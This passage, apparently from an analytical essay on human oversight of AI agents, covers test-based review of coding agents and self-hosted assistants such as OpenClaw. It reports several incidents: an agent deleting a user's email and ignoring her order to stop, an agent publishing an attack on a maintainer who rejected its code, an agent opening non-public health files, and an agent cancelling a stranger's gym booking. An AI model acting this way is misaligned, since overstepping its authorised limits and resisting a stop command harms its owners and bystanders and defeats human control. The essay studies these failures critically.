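Sumner had real authority over the result, because he could have refused to merge it and had good evidence for that decision. But a translation is unusually easy to supervise, because the old program defines what the new one should do and the tests existed before the agents started. A programmer who wants a new feature has neither advantage. If an agent misunderstands her request and writes both the feature and its tests, the tests may pass because they contain the same misunderstanding.

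Someone therefore has to read the tests, but people seem to read them least. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some work unreviewed. For agents' changes, the no-review rate was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. The paper suggests that projects reserve review for riskier changes. Skipping review of tests makes sense if they are a minor extra, but not if the team relies on them instead of reading the code.

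### Lost or moved?

These findings could mean that programmers have lost their authority. They accept nearly every prompt, and most of the paid testers let a dangerous command through. Resilient Cyber concludes that the human in the loop is not working as a meaningful safety check.

The other reading is that authority has moved from individual actions to goals, tests and the power to interrupt. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and its later study of 400,000 sessions gives this some support. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. However, Anthropic had a model identify and count these decisions, and a count is a poor measure of their importance. One bad choice about how to store passwords could do more harm than ten bad choices about page layout.

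People stop studying the prompts under both interpretations, so the acceptance rate isn't enough to tell which is correct. The interpretations differ on what people still do well.

| Experiment | If authority has been lost | If authority has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Put a wrong goal into an agent's plan | Most programmers accept it | Most notice it |
| Send an agent off course during a task | They interrupt too late or never | They interrupt before it does damage |
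| Ask programmers to explain code they merged | They can't say what it does or when it would fail | They can explain the parts that matter |
| Break a feature on purpose | The tests still pass | The tests fail |

A company could also pick 1,000 agent-written changes, have people carefully review a random half, and accept or reject the rest based only on tests. After a year, it would compare the number of defects in the two halves, including defects in changes that nobody reverted. If the numbers were about the same, human review would have added little safety.

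Until someone runs such experiments, the second reading fits skilled people with good tests, like Sumner, better than everyone else. A person who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one has no more control over the goal than over the commands. Anthropic rated users' knowledge of each task and looked for hard evidence that they got what they wanted. By that standard, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and people of intermediate skill or better in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

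Employers can weaken this kind of authority too. The company that doubled its output had a target for the number of merged changes, which did not measure the shrinking share that people examined. A programmer who must meet such a target has a reason to accept whatever passes the tests.

### Fields without automatic tests

Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

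A benefits office could build a rough equivalent of a test suite from old cases. It might give an agent 2,000 claims that tribunals have already decided and find that the agent reaches the same result in 1,960. The comparison would expose crude mistakes but show little about how the agent would handle a claimant whose situation resembles none of the old ones. A change in the law would also make some of the stored answers wrong.

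Interrupting an agent also helps less when its mistakes take effect immediately. A programmer can usually undo a bad change before customers see it, but a family may miss its rent before anyone corrects a wrong refusal. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, but nearly half of the sample came from software engineering.

Supervision by tests transfers best to the parts of a job whose answers someone can work out independently, such as the amount of a benefit or whether a cited court case exists. No test can establish whether a witness is honest or a pipeline needs a different valve, so a reviewer has to weigh the evidence again. If an employer in such a field dropped case-by-case approval because programmers had, it might be giving up its only check.

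## Agents that people install for themselves

A bookkeeper with an agent on her own laptop has no test suite and no colleague to check its work. If the agent pays the wrong account, she may first hear of it from a supplier who is still waiting for the money.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the best-known program of this kind in November 2025. It went through several names before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He had earlier spent 13 years building a company that formatted PDFs (Roytburg, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, 2026). In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

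OpenClaw is free, and anyone can read and change its code. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It sends each request to a language model, usually one run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and carries out the commands the model returns.

These agents need a lot of access to do their work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists keys for the language model, login details for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plugins. Some owners let them control smart home devices or trade shares. The agents can also extend themselves by installing "skills" (written instructions for a task) from a public registry or by changing their own code.

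Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for a question, these agents can start work on a schedule or when something happens. In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw suggests that a parent have the agent watch an inbox for school emails and send a message when homework is due. In another example, the owner's brother asks which iPad she bought for their father. She tells the agent to find out and reply, and it searches her email for the receipt and answers him. She approved the errand, but she doesn't see the search or the reply before the agent sends it.

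Hermes Agent, which the AI developer Nous Research released in February 2026, works in much the same way and is also free software. In *Hermes Desktop* (2026), Nous Research promises that after a week the agent "knows your projects, your preferences, and how you like things done". The agent remembers earlier sessions and writes its own skills. According to Oda, it can run tasks on a schedule and works with more than 20 messaging and email services.

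With either program, the owner is at most on the loop, and at three in the morning she is probably asleep.

### How many people use them

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, gives some of the most detailed figures for OpenClaw. It reports that in April 2026 OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running copies in over 80 countries. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply about six users for each copy of a program designed as a personal assistant. *ASTELD* also reports that anyone could reach roughly 500,000 copies from the internet, which would mean that nearly every running copy was exposed. The figures probably come from different kinds of counts. Several hundred thousand running copies is a reasonable estimate for that spring, but the number of people who relied on one is unknown.

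News stories and white papers quote OpenClaw's number of stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, more than any other figure. It had 372,800 stars by 19 May 2026, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), but had gained only 259 in the latest week. The total still counts people who starred the project and later deleted the program. It also counts people who never installed it, since some use stars as bookmarks, as *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) points out. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes projects that use fake stars to look successful and criminals who use them to spread malware, though this is not evidence that OpenClaw's stars are fake.

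Download counts are not much better, because a company's automated systems can fetch the same package thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* gives a large example from early May 2026, when daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. OpenClaw has designed an anonymous count of installations, but its documentation says the count would not measure people or engagement.

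Oda credits Hermes with 100,000 stars in three months in one place and "tens of thousands" in another. Amplifying's *Hermes Agent* ranks it first by amount of text processed among coding apps on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Unlike stars, this ranking measures use, but one agent working through the night can process as much text as hundreds of people asking occasional questions.

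Interest in OpenClaw has also gone up and down. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that changes to its core code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June, and that the number of new skills had peaked in March. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August with work by 933 contributors, 569 of them new, according to TechSpot. These figures measure the software's development better than its use.

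### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. By her own account, she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost track of her instruction while handling it and began deleting messages. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

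She had authorised the agent only to make suggestions, but the login she gave it also allowed it to delete emails. She had stated her rule only in conversation, and nothing enforced it. Her email account could have enforced it if she had connected the agent with permission to read but not to delete. Once the deletions began, only she knew about them, and she could stop them from only one machine.

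Yue took responsibility for the incident and called it a beginner's mistake. No one else needed to, since the lost messages were hers. She was more competent than almost any other owner and had explicitly reserved the decision for herself, but for several minutes she could not stop the agent.

### A hostile post

In the other case, the person harmed was a stranger. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Willison writes that in February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh judged that the change came from an AI agent and closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

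At first nobody could say who was behind it. Willison suspected OpenClaw partly because the account's profile had a row of crab and lobster emoji. The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent was an experiment in contributing to scientific software. It had its own accounts and used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner denied ordering the attack but left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

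According to that explanation, the owner had authorised the agent to write code and publish a blog, but not to target anyone. Nobody can check this while the owner remains anonymous. The owner could have switched the agent off at any time. GitHub could have suspended the account and the blog's host could have removed the post, but only after noticing the problem or receiving a complaint. Under Kiener's theory of responsibility, the owner would have to answer to Shambaugh even without having intended the post. An unsigned explanation is a poor answer because Shambaugh can't ask a court or an employer to act on it.

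Shambaugh was also exercising human authority when he reviewed an AI system's work and rejected it, and he suffered for doing so. Whether people can refuse without being punished usually depends on their employer, but a volunteer has no employer to protect him from a stranger's agent.

### What developers disclose

People choosing an agent may find little public information about its safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. The developers of 25 agents had published no results of internal safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the language model inside it. Four others had no documented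 way to stop them.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, but Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the record and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The index covers neither OpenClaw, which was five weeks old at the cut-off, nor Hermes, which did not yet exist. Better disclosure would help users of these agents less than it would help a company's customers. The owner of an OpenClaw agent picks its model, skills and permissions, so the tested version may differ greatly from the one on her laptop. Staufer and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in business software, where neither the platform nor the customer can fully control or inspect what the other contributes.

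### Official responses

China was early to restrict the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, doing so in March 2026 because of leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. At the same time, several Chinese cities announced support for businesses built around it. The restrictions applied to institutions the state already controls, and people could still run the program at home.

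The United States has responded by writing standards. In February the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, began an initiative on agents, including their security and how they identify themselves. Its standards will be voluntary. A company selling agents to banks has good reason to follow them, but a hobbyist who changes an agent's code has little reason to.

The Dutch data protection authority warned people in February not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for people who want the agent to read their email, which often contains such data.

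### Why the usual rules miss self-run software

The EU's AI Act places no deployer's duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the bookkeeper has none if her agent pays her household bills. If it pays her clients' invoices, she may count as a deployer, but the oversight rules in Article 26 apply only to high-risk uses, and paying invoices is not one of them. The act also exempts free and open-source systems from its rules for providers unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to certain transparency duties.

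Rules for employers can't control every agent that people install for themselves. An office can forbid unapproved tools, as the Transportation Department does, but it can't see what its staff run on their own phones, and self-employed people have no employer.

Regulators would also struggle to find the owners. OpenClaw's update service stores no user or device identifier. This is good for privacy, but the project would have no list of people to warn individually if a version turned out to be dangerous.

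### Possible points of control

Several other parties could still limit what a self-run agent does.

| Point of control | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to refuse, or close an account | Models on the owner's computer; work split among providers |
| Hosting company | Shut down a rented server | Copies on home computers |
| App store or skill registry | Remove dangerous add-ons | Skills that agents write themselves |
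| Bank | Hold a payment until a person confirms it | Harm that involves no payment |
| Employer | Block agents from work accounts and computers | Private devices and the self-employed |
| Owner's liability | Make owners pay for harm to others | Anonymous owners; harm to the owner herself |

Model providers could oversee the most agents, because nearly all those in the index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and many OpenClaw owners use the same companies. But a provider sees an agent's requests without knowing what its owner wanted, and Shambaugh's attacker used several providers. To oversee agents well, the three companies would have to read much of their customers' private correspondence, which few people would consider an increase in human authority.

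ClawHub, the registry where people share skills for OpenClaw, is a weaker point of control than it looks. It grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that anyone else had looked at them. About 85% of the readable listings contained text suggesting sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using passwords. The search behind that figure was broad, since a web address could count as evidence of network access, and many of these skills must be harmless.

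ClawHub runs three automatic scanners, but they disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, the best scanner caught about 61% and the worst about 22%. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates for the whole registry may differ.

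A bank can act at the moment a mistake becomes costly, whichever agent or model made it. If it asked the bookkeeper to confirm all 60 of her monthly payments, she would probably start approving them unread, as programmers do with their prompts. If it asked only about new payees and sums above €2,000, she would get five requests a month and could check each one. A wrong payment of €300 to a familiar supplier would still go through, but she could probably get that money back.

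Other services could follow the same principle. An email provider could keep deleted messages for 30 days, and a website could ask a person to confirm a cancellation. But a service can treat agents differently from people only if it can tell them apart. According to the index, only seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that let a website recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary browser.

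Liability applies only after harm occurs, but the prospect of it gives an owner a reason to limit the agent's access. It also gives victims a chance of compensation. Both effects depend on whether someone can identify the owner. GitHub's terms already make a person responsible for each automated account. To help someone in Shambaugh's position, GitHub would also need a procedure for revealing the responsible person's name, at least to a court.

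### Does the GitHub breach belong here?

Oda's main evidence for extending her argument from armies to personal software is a theft of code from GitHub. On 18 May 2026, attackers uploaded a malicious update to Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor. The add-on had a verified publisher and about 2.2 million installs. The update was on the editor's main marketplace for only about 18 minutes, but the editor installs updates automatically, and at least one GitHub employee's computer received it. The update collected passwords and keys, which the attackers used to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. They offered them for sale at $50,000 or more.

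She writes in her summary that the add-on compromised the repositories "in 18 minutes", but according to her detailed account, 18 minutes is how long the update was available, not how long the theft took.

The breach is good evidence against what she calls the availability assumption, the belief that if a program is popular, someone must have tested it. Millions of installs and a verified badge did not protect users from a bad update. People who choose OpenClaw for its stars, or a skill for its downloads, rely on similar signals. The theft also shows how much an attacker can reach through one person's computer, which is a reason to keep an agent that holds many passwords off a work machine.

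But it is weak evidence that people are losing authority to AI. No AI agent had to make a decision for this attack to succeed, and the same theft could have happened in 2015. Criminals stole the keys and chose what to copy, and the employee had delegated nothing except the installation of updates. The cases of Yue's inbox and the post about Shambaugh support Oda's argument far better. Yue's agent did something she had reserved for herself, and the owner of the agent that wrote about Shambaugh denied ordering the post.

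### When the owner is known

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

In this case, parliament had a company it could question. Holding the company to account also required someone to trace the access to OpenAI's agent and the government to learn of it. A legislature has some means of getting answers from a company, because companies have managers, records and a business to protect.

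Even so, the news took about three months to reach the government, and the matter took about four to reach a hearing. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Either way, people whose information was in the files could not take precautions until they heard about it. A duty to report within days of discovery would shorten only the delay after discovery, and how soon a company discovers a problem depends on how closely it watches its agents.

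If a hobbyist's copy of OpenClaw had opened the same files, Medicare's own records might have shown little more than an internet address. The owner might not have known what the agent had done, or might have had good reason not to tell anyone.

### Do personal agents give their owners more power?

Defenders of these programs can reply that agents increase people's control over decisions. A person who hands over her dull correspondence has more time for decisions she cares about. Companies and governments already use staff and software to deal with her, and an agent gives her help of her own. Marta, who was refused a bank loan because of another woman's phone bill, could have an agent write to the credit agency every week until it corrected her file. The OpenClaw project describes its software as something people can shape around their lives and "actually own".

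Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw, and recorded whether the agent had given them what they cared about. In posts about what the agent could do by itself, it had done so 77% of the time. In posts about supervising the agent, people mostly did not get what they cared about, whether that was reliability, cost, privacy or anything else the study covered. The lowest rate was 35%, for keeping track of what the agent spent.

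People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and those with a grievance may post more. The choice of categories also explains some of the contrast, since someone who writes about a security scare is unlikely to be pleased. Still, the pattern fits Yue's experience. An agent can help its owner get much more done and also make it harder for her to stop the agent.

An agent can also serve its owner at the expense of a stranger who has no say in the matter. In August an Australian man asked his assistant for a morning booking at a gym, where he was fourth on the waiting list. The agent found that the website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and, in a message that Willison quotes, told the man he had moved up to third.

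The defence is convincing for the owner's own affairs when she can undo the mistakes. She is entitled to let a program sort her inbox badly, just as she could sort it badly herself. The defence is much less convincing for payments, other people's bookings and anything published under a real person's name, where a bank or website has good reason to require a person's approval.

People who struggle with forms and computers may gain the most from an agent, but they are also less likely to notice that it has too much access. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned in January that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 made it easier for such people to install, but they still have to switch on the sandbox themselves if they want untrusted code to run in a sealed-off area.
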